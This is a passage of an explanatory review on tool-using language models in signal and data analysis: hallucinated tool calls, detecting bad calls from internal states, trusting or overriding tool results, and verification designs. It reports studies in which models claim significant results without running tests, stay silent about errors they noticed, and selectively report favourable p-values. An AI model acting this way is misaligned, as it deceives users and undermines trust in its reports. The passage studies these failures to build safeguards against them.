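But the version that reasoned also improved much more on the training task. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28. Training may have changed the reasoning version more, and a model that learned as much without written reasoning might hallucinate just as often. The increases in hallucination are also much smaller in the large models, which are closer to the ones people use.

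The test also counts any attempt to use the irrelevant tool as a hallucination, even though a model that calls a calculator for a weather question has claimed nothing about the weather. Its scope is narrow, since each request needs only one step and the right tool is always missing.

When the right tool exists but fails, reasoning seems to help. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing the written reasoning from their agents raised fabrication by 8.3 percentage points. Writing out its reasoning may help a model notice that a result looks wrong, but may also encourage it to work around a missing tool. Research on hallucination more generally is also mixed. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study in which supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, and another in which reinforcement learning often increased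 it even after supervised training.

*The Reasoning Trap* did not involve signal analysis. Its results seem most relevant to systems with a fixed set of tools, such as VitalAgent, which had no function for inferring stress. A model that can write its own code can try to build a missing tool, so it has less need to make one up.

Yin and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem. Telling the model not to use tools that weren't provided lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. This fits Sethi and colleagues' explanation, since the instruction forbids something without naming an alternative. Training the model on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its score on the original tool task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

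### Can a model's internal values reveal a bad call?

A model's internal values may show that a tool call is wrong before the tool runs. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small classifier to look for such signs. As the model writes a call, its final layer produces a list of numbers, h, for each token. The classifier receives

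$$z = \left[\, h_{\text{name}},\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_{\text{arg},j},\ h_{\text{end}} \right]$$

which joins the numbers for the start of the tool's name, the average over the k tokens of the arguments, and the numbers for the closing bracket. From these it estimates the probability that the call is wrong. Healy and colleagues labelled a call as a hallucination if its name or arguments differed from a reference call, so the classifier looks for wrong calls in general.

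| Model | Accuracy (%) | Bad calls caught (%) | Warnings that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86 | 53 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 61 | 71 |
| Qwen 7B | 74 | 62 | 34 |

The classifier missed between 38% and 47% of the bad calls. On Qwen 7B's calls, about two thirds of the classifier's warnings were false alarms. Of those 2,000 calls, 333 were bad, so a detector that approved every call would have been 83% accurate, compared with 74% for the classifier.

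A simpler method is to ask the model for the same call several times and check whether the answers agree. With GPT-OSS-20B, this caught 79% of the bad calls without any false alarms, while Healy and colleagues' classifier caught 53%. They report a higher recall for the classifier, 86%, which is an average over good and bad calls. For Qwen 7B, the classifier caught more bad calls than repeated sampling (62% against about 45%). It also adds almost no computation, while repeated sampling generates every call three times.

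Yin and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could use their trained model's internal state to separate correct from hallucinated responses with only about 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

These methods require access to a model's internal values, which companies don't usually provide for their commercial models. Healy and colleagues studied calls for tasks such as calculating loan payments and body mass index, where the user's question contains the correct arguments. A question about a vibration recording usually doesn't specify the right filter band, so a wrong choice may be harder to detect.

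## Does the model know when to believe its tools?

Models often don't know when to believe their tools. A model can override a correct result with its own reasoning and make a claim that no measurement supports. It can also adopt a wrong result, like the earlier heart rate of 150 bpm, so that its claim is grounded but wrong. Forcing a model to repeat whatever its tools return would prevent overriding, but it would also pass on every error the tools make.

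### Overriding a correct result

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models that run Python while solving mathematics problems. They used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the solving model's reasoning contradicted the output of its code, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its reasoning rather than the output.

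In a "Tool Ignored" error, the code returns the correct answer but the model gives a wrong one. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18. The squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the horizontal axis is 18, so the model may have assumed that those points were the closest. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four problem sets.

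The 15% may include answers that went wrong for other reasons. The auditor was instructed to check whether the code's result was correct, not whether the model had considered and rejected it. Two of the eight models in the wider study were also told in their prompt that they "can choose to believe or not believe" the code's result.

To help models decide, Xu and colleagues use the model's confidence while it was writing the code. If p_i is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position i, and the code has n tokens, the confidence is

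$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

This is a geometric mean, so a few very uncertain tokens pull it down. If C is at least 0.96, the software adds a sentence to the model's reasoning telling it to believe the result. Otherwise, it adds one telling the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning.

Average accuracy over five problem sets rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. The model that Bai and colleagues trained to use code went from 55.5% to 61.2%. The gains also varied by problem set, averaging 12.8 points on one and 2.0 on another across the four 7-billion-parameter models. The 7.5-point gain includes a rise from 53.3% to 66.7% on a set of only 30 problems, which is four more correct answers.

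Accuracy fell both when the threshold was so low that the model always relied on its code and when it was so high that the model never did. The confidence score must therefore carry some information about when to rely on the result. But it measures the model's confidence in what it wrote, not whether the code suits the data. In the bearing example, a model could write the wrong sampling rate of 48,000 with complete confidence, and the method would then make it rely on the false peak at 433.6 Hz.

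A model can also override a tool's result when it writes its final answer. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the results of medical studies. In one test with the explicit rules for each task removed, the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, called a calculator eight times to grade the evidence. All eight labels were correct and went back into the model's input, but the model replaced four with wrong ones in its final output.

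In one of those cases, about patients returning to hospital after a stroke, the calculator returned "serious" and the model wrote "not serious". The model had checked whether the confidence interval ruled out the possibility of no effect, but not whether the studies contained enough data. Eight calls are too few to establish a rate, since four out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Xie and colleagues also caution that the four-out-of-eight figure isn't an overall error rate.

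### Adopting a wrong result

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested the opposite error with 14 models. They let each of three tools run normally and then altered its output before the model saw it:

- A search engine's results for 418 factual questions gave a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one.
- A second language model's summaries of papers and novels had one main claim replaced with a false one.
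- A Python tool returned wrong numbers for 300 arithmetic problems.

Software multiplied or divided every number in the Python tool's output by r = 1 + p/100, with p between 1 and 100. The errors therefore ranged from about 1% to a doubling or halving of the number. In half of the problems, the software also flipped the sign.

| Tool | Right without the tool (%) | Adopted the wrong result (%) | Adopted it on questions they could answer (%) |
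|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Second language model | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Python | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The last column covers questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. Believing a search engine about the current chancellor can be reasonable, because the office may have changed hands since the model's training. Arithmetic doesn't change, so believing a wrong Python result is harder to excuse. The Python tests are also closer to signal analysis. However, the prompt told the models to use the Python tool, which may have encouraged them to accept its output.

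Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3% of the wrong Python results, while GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. Yang and colleagues tested four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, only on web search, and those models adopted 49% to 59% of the wrong answers.

### Models check what is easy to check

Models adopted only 14.7% of the Python results with a flipped sign, which is easy to notice, compared with 56.3% of those with the right sign. Among results with the right sign, they adopted wrong sums in 20.5% of runs and wrong products in 64.4%, with 1,050 runs for each.

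If a tool returns a number 15% too high, the error is easier to spot in a sum than in a product. For 412.35 + 268.9, the tool returns about 783, but a glance shows that the sum should be about 680. For 412.35 × 268.9, it returns about 127,500. A rough estimate of 400 × 270 = 108,000 casts doubt on that result, but making the estimate takes more work and would not catch an error of a few percent.

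The difference suggests that models do check results, but mostly when checking takes little effort. With both kinds of sign included, models adopted 42.7% of all wrong products and 42.1% of those they could calculate correctly without the tool, so inability to multiply doesn't explain why they accept wrong results. Evidently, a model can be able to do a calculation and still not do it once a tool has returned a number.

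If so, models are likely to accept wrong results from signal-processing code, because they can't recompute a 4,096-point Fourier transform in their reasoning. They can only check whether the output is plausible, and this check can miss even large errors. When the software changed numbers by a factor of about 2 to 100, models adopted 24.5% of the altered numbers. The wrong sampling rate in the bearing example causes an error within this range, changing the frequency by a factor of four.

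Nearly every model made more calls when the Python results were wrong, perhaps because it had detected an error. Repeating a calculation didn't help, because the software applied the same factor to a given problem every time and so returned the same wrong number. Asking the tool to print the number 1 would have exposed the fault.

Models also detected problems without reporting them. When two Qwen models answered with the wrong Python result, their reasoning had mentioned the correct value 64% and 73% of the time. Across web search and Python, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong result included a warning to the user.

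How a number reaches the model can also affect whether the model accepts it. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when the Python tool returned them, but only 1.8% when a user's message contained the same numbers. The models had no tool in the second setup, so they presumably did the arithmetic themselves. Models might therefore check precomputed measurements in a prompt more carefully than tool results, but probably only when they can redo the calculation. With web search, where there was nothing to recalculate, the two rates were nearly the same (75.4% and 77.4%).

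Yang and colleagues then told the models to verify suspicious results with further calls. This lowered adoption of wrong Python results from 40.2% to 30.4% without reducing accuracy when the tool was right. Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge worked about as well for Python, but for web search it also lowered accuracy when the results were correct, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Prompting a model to be more sceptical can therefore make it reject correct results.

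### A fault classifier and seven language models

Kim measured both errors in one experiment and compared the models against the tool alone. The main test uses 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. There are 25 normal runs and 25 for each of five faults, such as a sticking valve.

Seven models read a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables and chose one of the six diagnoses. They then read the same summary with an added line giving a specialist classifier's diagnosis. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, trained on 300 other runs.

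| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.67 |
| Language models shown the specialist's label | 77.43 |
| Specialist alone | 83.33 |
| Perfect choice between the model's own diagnosis and the specialist's | 92.76 |

The tool raised accuracy by 12.8 points (first two rows), but using the specialist without a language model would have added another 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.0).

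The seven models gave 1,050 answers in total. In 295 cases, the specialist was right and the model alone was wrong. After seeing the specialist's label, the model still gave a wrong answer in 140 of these cases (47.5%). In another 99 cases, the model alone was right and the specialist was wrong, and the model gave up its correct answer in 15 of them (15.2%). The models therefore failed to correct their mistakes much more often than they gave up correct answers.

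The 5.9-point gap follows from these counts. Compared with the specialist, the models lost the 140 missed corrections and 9 cases where both had been right. They gained the 84 correct answers they kept and 3 cases where both had been wrong:

$$\frac{140 + 9 - 84 - 3}{1{,}050} \approx 5.9\%$$

The 15 harmful acceptances don't widen this gap, because the specialist was wrong in those cases too.

The averages hide large differences between models. The accuracies without the label are calculated from the published counts.

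| Model | Alone (%) | With the label (%) | Corrections accepted | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 82.0 | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7 | 74.7 | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7 | 78.0 | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7 | 72.0 | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
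| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7 | 84.0 | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |

Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the specialist's corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them but also copied most of the specialist's mistakes. It finished one run ahead of the specialist. No model was good at both accepting corrections and keeping its own right answers.

### Separating advice from chance

A language model can change its answer to an identical prompt, even with settings meant to keep it consistent. Kim therefore sent each prompt twice without the specialist's label before sending it with the label. The effect of bad advice is

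$$H = P(\text{wrong with advice} \mid \text{right at first}) - P(\text{wrong on repeat} \mid \text{right at first})$$

If 30% of a model's right answers become wrong after bad advice, but 10% become wrong when the prompt is repeated without it, the advice accounts for 20 percentage points. In the 99 cases where only the model was right, the models gave the specialist's wrong label 14 times when the prompt included it and never when the prompt was repeated without it, so they were copying the specialist in those cases rather than changing their answers by chance.

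### How far the result depends on the test

The wording of the prompt may explain some of the missed corrections. It instructed the models to "use only the evidence and the static reference" (a fixed description of the plant and its faults) and described the specialist's label as "not itself physical evidence". A model that followed this wording literally would ignore the label. The prompt also didn't include the specialist's accuracy. Kim acknowledges that the description of the label may have led models to discount it.

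Changing the prompt in other ways didn't close the gap:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Missed corrections (of 295) | Harmful acceptances (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4 | 140 | 15 |
| Told to weigh both diagnoses against the evidence | 76.1 | 161 | 6 |
| Same, and shown its own earlier diagnosis | 72.2 | 215 | 0 |

Both changes reduced harmful acceptances but caused more missed corrections. The gap was similar with a different classifier as the specialist. That classifier scored 84.0%, and the models that saw its label scored 78.2%. In tests on four models, more reasoning effort raised accuracy by 5.2 points without the label and by 2.2 points with it, though the confidence interval for the 2.2-point gain included zero.

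The specialist's lead also depends on how many of the runs are normal. The specialist labelled 14 of the 25 normal runs as faulty (56%), while the models given its label made this mistake in 9.7% of cases. Normal runs made up one sixth of the test. If they made up more than about 26%, and the error rates on normal and faulty runs stayed the same, the models with the label would overtake the specialist. Most real plants run normally most of the time, so an operator might prefer a model given the label, although retuning the specialist to raise fewer false alarms could be simpler.

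The 92.76% for a perfect choice may not be typical either, because Kim deliberately selected a specialist that made enough mistakes, and disagreed with the models often enough, for the experiment to work.

### Physical evidence makes bad advice easier to reject

In another experiment, Kim gave the seven models 72 bearing cases from the Case Western collection and told them that an engineer suspected a particular condition, which was wrong. The measurements came in one of two forms. The generic form gave general properties of the vibration, such as how its power was spread across frequency bands. The fault-specific form added the calculated fault frequencies, the envelope spectrum near each one, and an explanation of which frequency belongs to which fault.

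Among cases that a model diagnosed correctly with both forms of evidence, bad advice overturned far fewer answers when the evidence was fault-specific. Average H fell from 0.341 to 0.095, and six of the seven models improved. In one case, the envelope peak near the outer-race frequency was 23.5 times as strong as the surrounding background. That gives a model a concrete reason to reject an engineer's suspicion that the inner race is faulty, whereas the share of power between 1,500 and 3,000 Hz does not.

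The extra measurements probably matter more than the layout. When Kim grouped the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem without adding anything new, the models were no better at resisting bad advice.

Fault-specific evidence can also cause errors. On another set of bearing recordings, XJTU-SY, it reduced the share of damaged bearings that models labeled healthy from 48.3% to 0.6%. But the share of healthy bearings they labeled damaged rose from 26.1% to 87.5%, and overall accuracy barely changed. A list of measurements at every fault frequency may bias a model toward reporting a fault.

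### What carries over to a Fourier transform

The specialist in the chemical-plant test predicts a diagnosis from past examples, so it can be wrong even when used correctly. A Fourier transform instead computes the spectrum of the samples it is given, so a model has no good reason to replace the result with its own estimate. It can still have good reason to question the inputs or what the result means.

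| Tool | What can make the output wrong | A good reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | Bad data or wrong settings | The call gives a different sampling rate from the recording's details |
| Peak detector | The same, or a rule that doesn't suit the signal | The detected beats don't line up with the trace |
| Trained classifier | The same, or a case unlike its training examples | Independent measurements contradict the label |

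A correct output may also fail to answer the question, as when FFT summaries of a whole record hid a local change. The 47.5% rate of missed corrections therefore can't be applied to Fourier transforms. Models might reject fewer results from a tool that returns measurements than from one that returns judgments, but Kim didn't test this.

The comparison with the tool alone is useful for any system of this kind. Most studies of accuracy compare a model that has tools with one that doesn't, which can't show whether the model improves on the tools alone. If a tool returns only a measurement, the comparison needs a simple rule to turn it into a diagnosis. For the bearing, the rule could choose the fault whose calculated frequency is closest to the strongest envelope peak.

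On bearings, combining a language model with a classifier rarely beat the better of the two alone. Two classifiers scored 95.8% and 91.7% on the Case Western cases without a language model. Kim tested each classifier with seven language models and both forms of evidence, and all 28 combinations scored below the better of the classifier and the language model alone. On two other bearing collections, 22 comparisons had enough data to be informative. The combination was clearly better in one, clearly worse in three, and not clearly different in the other 18.

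## Which checks tie a claim to a measurement?

Software can check a model's claim against the signal, or it can write the claim itself from a test result so that the model can't alter it. Both approaches are better at catching invented findings than at catching real results that answer the wrong question. TS-Agent's critic and gate, like ReconPilot's self-check, mainly review evidence the model has already gathered. Stricter checks go back to the original data or control which results the model can report.

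### Testing an explanation on the signal

Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, describe ECG_ReasonEval, a system that checks written explanations of heart traces. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 receives a ten-second ECG and an explanation of it, and then works in three steps:

1. It lists every statement that code could test on the trace, leaving out diagnoses and vague remarks.
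2. It writes a Python function with one test for each statement. For "sinus tachycardia", a fast but otherwise normal rhythm, the test is whether the heart rate is above 100 bpm.
3. It runs the function on the trace and gets "true" or "false" for each statement. If the code crashes, the agent reads the error and rewrites it.

The function can use measurements from a neural network trained to mark where each wave of a heartbeat starts and ends.

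The researchers tested the checker on cardiologists' notes on real ECGs. It should accept nearly all the statements in these notes. The researchers then reversed the statements, changing "wide" to "narrow" or "regular" to "irregular", and the checker should reject these versions.

| Version of the checker | True statements confirmed (%) | True notes fully confirmed (%) | Inverted notes fully confirmed (%) |
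|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.0 | 66.9 | 12.4 |
| Without the wave-marking network | 75.4 | 58.1 | 12.8 |
| Without tools | 68.8 | 46.3 | 14.1 |
| With a weaker model (Claude 3 Haiku) | 50.6 | 24.4 | 2.7 |

Without the tools, the agent still wrote and ran code, but the code had to find the waves in the raw samples. This version fully confirmed 20.6 percentage points fewer of the true notes and accepted only 1.7 points more of the inverted ones, so good measurements mostly helped the checker recognize true statements. A checker that rejected everything would score zero, so Claude 3 Haiku's 2.7% is less impressive than it looks.

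The 12.4% figure may also make the full system look stricter than it is. An inverted note counts as accepted only if all its statements pass. If a note had two inverted statements and each independently passed 35% of the time, both would pass about 12% of the time. Xu and colleagues report only the rate for whole notes.

Physicians reviewed a sample of the cases in which the checker had rejected a cardiologist's statement. The wave-marking network caused 63% of these rejections. In another 17%, the code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong.

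Language models did much worse than the cardiologists. On four diagnostic tasks, no model had more than 30% of its explanations fully confirmed. The rate was 15% to 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3% to 6% for Claude Opus 4.5 reading a plot of the trace. A longer explanation has more chances to fail, so part of the gap may come from length.

A model's diagnostic accuracy correlated only weakly (0.18) with how often its explanations passed. In one case, Claude correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited deep downward waves that do not appear in the trace.

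### Comparing a proposed diagnosis with measurements

*Cardiologent* checks each reading before returning an answer. A fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model proposes a rhythm and gives reasons. Three instances of a general language model, called analysts, then compare this reading with measurements from deterministic tools, while another instance argues against their emerging conclusion. If its objection stands, the reading fails the check and goes back for another round of tool use.

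The system also has a rule based on what each sensor can detect. An optical pulse sensor cannot show the small electrical wave before a heartbeat or the width of the main electrical spike, so the system treats any claim about either one as a fabrication if it comes from pulse data alone, even if the claim is true.

With only the pulse signal, the fine-tuned model scored an average F1 of 0.367 across seven rhythm classes. The full agent scored 0.425, and the best general-purpose model scored 0.198. Most of the agent's lead over the general-purpose model therefore came from fine-tuning rather than from the tools and debate. These scores measure accuracy and don't show whether the agent's claims are grounded in measurements.

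A separate critic edits the final report on each patient, removing findings that the signals don't support and references that the system never retrieved. But if the critic's output is malformed, the system keeps the unchecked draft.

### A correct count of invented answers

*Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores spoken tests used to screen for Alzheimer's disease. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, picks out a person's answers from a transcript, and deterministic functions count them. This should stop the model from inventing scores, but it still sometimes invented the answers being counted. In a test that asks people to keep subtracting 7 from 100, it listed numbers that the person had never said, so the score could be wrong even if the function counted correctly.

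The researchers therefore added a verifier, a second agent that compares the model's output with the transcript and sends errors back for correction. The table shows how often the system's scores exactly matched the human ones for 68 people.

| Task | Full system (%) | Without verifier (%) | Without functions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting sevens | 82.4 | 70.6 | 63.2 |
| Saying what two things have in common | 82.3 | 64.7 | 67.6 |
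| Recalling words after ten minutes | 94.1 | 94.1 | 27.9 |
| Weighted average of the six tasks other than word recall | 90.5 | 85.5 | 79.2 |

The functions made the largest difference in the word-recall test, which involves a lot of counting. The verifier helped most in the other two tasks shown, where the model has to interpret what the person meant.

The system accepts the result after three attempts, even if the verifier still rejects it. When the verifier flagged the invented subtraction answers, the model deleted them but didn't go back for the real answers it had missed. The verifier also overrode a mark that matched the human assessor's.

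In one published example, a model passed an invented item to a function and the verifier missed it. A person named 12 animals and the model listed all 12, but the list it passed to the counting function had 13, including a bear that nobody had mentioned. The verifier approved the output and reported that all 12 animals were in the transcript. The extra animal wouldn't change the score, because 11 are enough for full credit.

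### Finding the number is not enough

A simple check is to search the tool outputs for each number in an answer. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested this check on papers written by AI research agents. They labelled 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A search for the value alone accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. It would also accept one radio emitter's power reported as its neighbour's.

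Their own checker also scores whether the words around a number identify the right source, and compares that score with scores for similar numbers nearby. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only 23% of the claims it examined, and most of the others were traceable too, so the lack of a certificate doesn't show that a claim was invented.

Developers of financial tools use related rules. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) describes a system that does not accept files written by the model as evidence for the model's own numbers. It also rejects a matching value from a different run. *NumTrace* (2026) proposes recording the exact source, company, period, unit and calculation for every number in a report. For a signal, such a record could hold the channel, time interval and sampling rate.

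### Letting code run the test and write the claim

In *CogEEGAgent* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model has much less to do. The system analyses EEGs from psychology experiments. A typical question is whether the brain responds differently when people make a mistake than when they answer correctly.

A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

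In earlier diagnostics, the team gave six open models 50 analysis tasks and tools for running statistical tests. Mistral-7B ran no tests but claimed a significant result on 46 of the 50 tasks. Under a measure based only on the text of its conclusions, it had completed 100% of the tasks. Three other models also ran no tests and claimed significance on 27 to 49 tasks. Qwen2.5-32B got usable test results on 46 tasks. It never claimed significance without running a test when it had the tools, but sometimes did when the researchers took them away.

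Checking that a test ran is not enough, because a test with too few usable measurements can return "not a number", which simple software may mistake for a finding of no effect. One version of the system detected this and repeated the analysis with a looser limit on noisy data. On one set of recordings, this raised the share of completed tasks from 76.8% to 86.1%, but the extra results relied on data that the stricter limit would have excluded.

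The main design prevents claims without tests by giving code control of everything after the choice of analysis:

1. The model matches the user's request to a registered analysis, which a human curator has prepared, or declines.
2. Code fills in the details, including which two conditions to compare and which groups of electrodes and time windows to consider.
3. Code runs every candidate combination of electrodes and time window on one group of participants, the discovery group.
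4. The model picks a candidate. If its pick isn't the one that a preset rule selects, the system stops.
5. Code records the choice, opens the data from a second group of participants, the confirmation group, and runs the test once. The model can no longer change anything.
6. Code checks whether the result survives leaving out each participant in turn, and then writes the report from the test output.

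The model never receives the raw samples or the confirmation results. If any required check fails, the system releases no report, whereas the verifier for the cognitive tests eventually accepts a disputed answer. In step 4, the model only applies a preset rule, which a line of code could do with the same result, so its useful contribution is interpreting the request.

Hou and colleagues tested the whole process with 21 requests written by another language model. The system released reports for the three requests it was meant to answer, which concerned brain responses to mistakes, unrelated words and unexpected sounds. For the response to mistakes, it chose the analysis using data from eight people and confirmed it on data from eight others (p = 0.0025).

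The system released nothing for the other 18 requests, but in three cases this was partly luck. Those three requests were too vague, and the model should have declined them. It chose an analysis for each anyway, and code blocked the reports only because earlier requests had already used up those analyses. If the requests had come in a different order, the vague ones might have produced reports.

### How a real result can support a false claim

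An agent can run a genuine test, copy the result correctly and still draw a false conclusion. When there is no real effect, about 5% of tests give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. If an agent runs m independent tests and reports only the best, the probability of at least one false positive is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m$$

When there is no real effect, a single test has a 5% chance of returning a p-value below 0.05. With 12 independent tests, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Suppose the lowest p-value among the 12 is 0.03. The statement "this test returned 0.03" is grounded, because the result can be found in the log. The claim that the brain responds differently has much weaker support, because a p-value that low is common among 12 tests even when there is no effect.

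Hou and colleagues measured this effect using recordings from 20 people. They shuffled the measurements' condition labels, so any significant difference was a false positive. One experiment had nine candidate combinations of electrodes and time window, and the other had 12.

| Candidates | Expected if independent (%) | Measured, reporting the best (%) | Measured, with held-out confirmation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
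| 9 | 37.0 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 46.0 | 21.2 | 4.8 |
| Average | 41.5 | 16.5 | 4.9 |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts because the candidates aren't independent. Nearby electrodes and overlapping time windows pick up much of the same brain activity. Reporting the best result still more than tripled the intended 5% rate. With held-out confirmation, the system chose a candidate using half the data and tested it once on the other half. The second half had no influence on the choice, so the 5% rate applied again.

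Researchers can also correct for multiple tests without setting data aside. The Bonferroni method divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 tests a p-value must be below about 0.004. The max-T method shuffles the labels many times, records the strongest result from any candidate each time, and requires the real result to beat 95% of those records. To compare the methods, the team added artificial effects of moderate size to the data and counted how often each method found them:

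| Method | False positives (%) | Real effects found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One analysis fixed in advance | 5.0 | 47.2 |
| Best result, no correction | 16.5 | 95.2 |
| Bonferroni | 2.0 | 82.2 |
| Max-T | 5.1 | 89.9 |
| Held-out confirmation | 4.9 | 67.9 |

The fixed analysis missed many effects because it often tested the wrong electrodes or time window. Held-out confirmation missed more than max-T, in part because its final test used only half the data. But both max-T and Bonferroni need a complete list of everything the agent tried. Hou and colleagues recommend max-T when that list is trustworthy and held-out confirmation when it isn't.

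### Do agents select results in this way?

Current agents select favourable results, at least when the prompt encourages it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

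Asking for a compelling finding invites a search for one, so a neutral question might produce fewer false positives. Pressure alone doesn't always produce them, though. In tests by Hou and colleagues, some prompts mentioned needing a significant effect before a grant deadline, but the Qwen-based systems correctly reported no effect in all 90 runs.

Some of the agents tested by Gunsilius and colleagues tried to correct for multiple tests. This didn't solve the problem, because the agents chose which analyses to include in the correction after seeing the data, so the correction depended on the results.

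The researchers' own solution is to reset the agent and rerun it on many random subsets of the data. They then estimate how much a favourable result affects the agent's choice of analysis:

$$\lambda = \frac{P(\text{agent picks the analysis} \mid \text{its result looks at least as good})}{P(\text{agent picks the analysis})}$$

By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. If an agent picks an analysis twice as often when its result looks good, λ is 2, so a reported 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%. The method requires many extra runs and an agent whose choices follow a stable pattern.

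Reading the finished report is a poor substitute for these checks. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that many reports that resulted from a selective search passed a review of their methods. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a team whose agent helps people compare two versions of a product. The agent sometimes recommended removing days with unfavourable readings, and the team now audits completed sessions, rather than the finished reports, for searches across measures or time windows.

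The same thing could happen with a vibration recording. A model could try one filter band after another until a peak appeared near a fault frequency, then report only that band, with real code, settings and output.

### What the checks cost and what they miss

| Check | What it can catch | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: code tests each statement | Findings that aren't in the trace | Errors by the wave-marking network | New code for every explanation |
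| *Cardiologent*: analysts compare a reading with measurements | Readings that conflict with the measurements | Conflicts that no model instance notices | Many model calls for about ten seconds of signal |
| Kang and colleagues: a verifier rereads the transcript | Invented answers | Missed answers, and errors left after three attempts | Repeated model calls |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues: software matches numbers to sources | Numbers from the wrong run | Correctly copied results of a bad experiment | About three quarters of claims remain uncertified |
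| Hou and colleagues: code runs a registered analysis | Claims without a test, and lucky results from a search | The wrong analysis for the request | A prepared catalogue, and data set aside for confirmation |

CogEEGAgent has the tightest control over claims but answers the fewest questions. It can run only the analyses in its catalogue, so it would have to decline an open question such as "Is anything unusual in this recording?" For each analysis, a curator must decide how to clean the data, which conditions to compare, which electrodes and time windows to allow, and how to choose among them. A poor decision would affect every report, and the later checks wouldn't detect it.

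Held-out confirmation also needs data that the system can set aside. Data from an experiment with 40 participants is easy to divide, but a doctor with one short heart trace has no second group. Splitting the trace would leave less data in each half, and a faulty sensor or unusual patient would affect both halves.

The model can also match a request to the wrong analysis. Hou and colleagues tested this step with 40 answerable requests. The model chose correctly for 39 and a keyword-based program for 33, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The model's one error was on a request about the brain's response to unexpected sounds, for which it chose the analysis for the brain's response to mistakes. It did so in all three repeats, so asking again and comparing the answers wouldn't have revealed the error.

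The system's consistency checks couldn't catch it either. They blocked all 200 plans in which the researchers had introduced an internal contradiction, such as swapping the order of the two conditions. But when the researchers replaced the right analysis with a different valid one in 40 plans, the checks accepted all 40, because each plan was internally consistent and conflicted only with the user's request. A user could then receive a genuine, confirmed p-value for a question they hadn't asked, and would have to notice that the report compared mistakes with correct answers instead of one sound with another.
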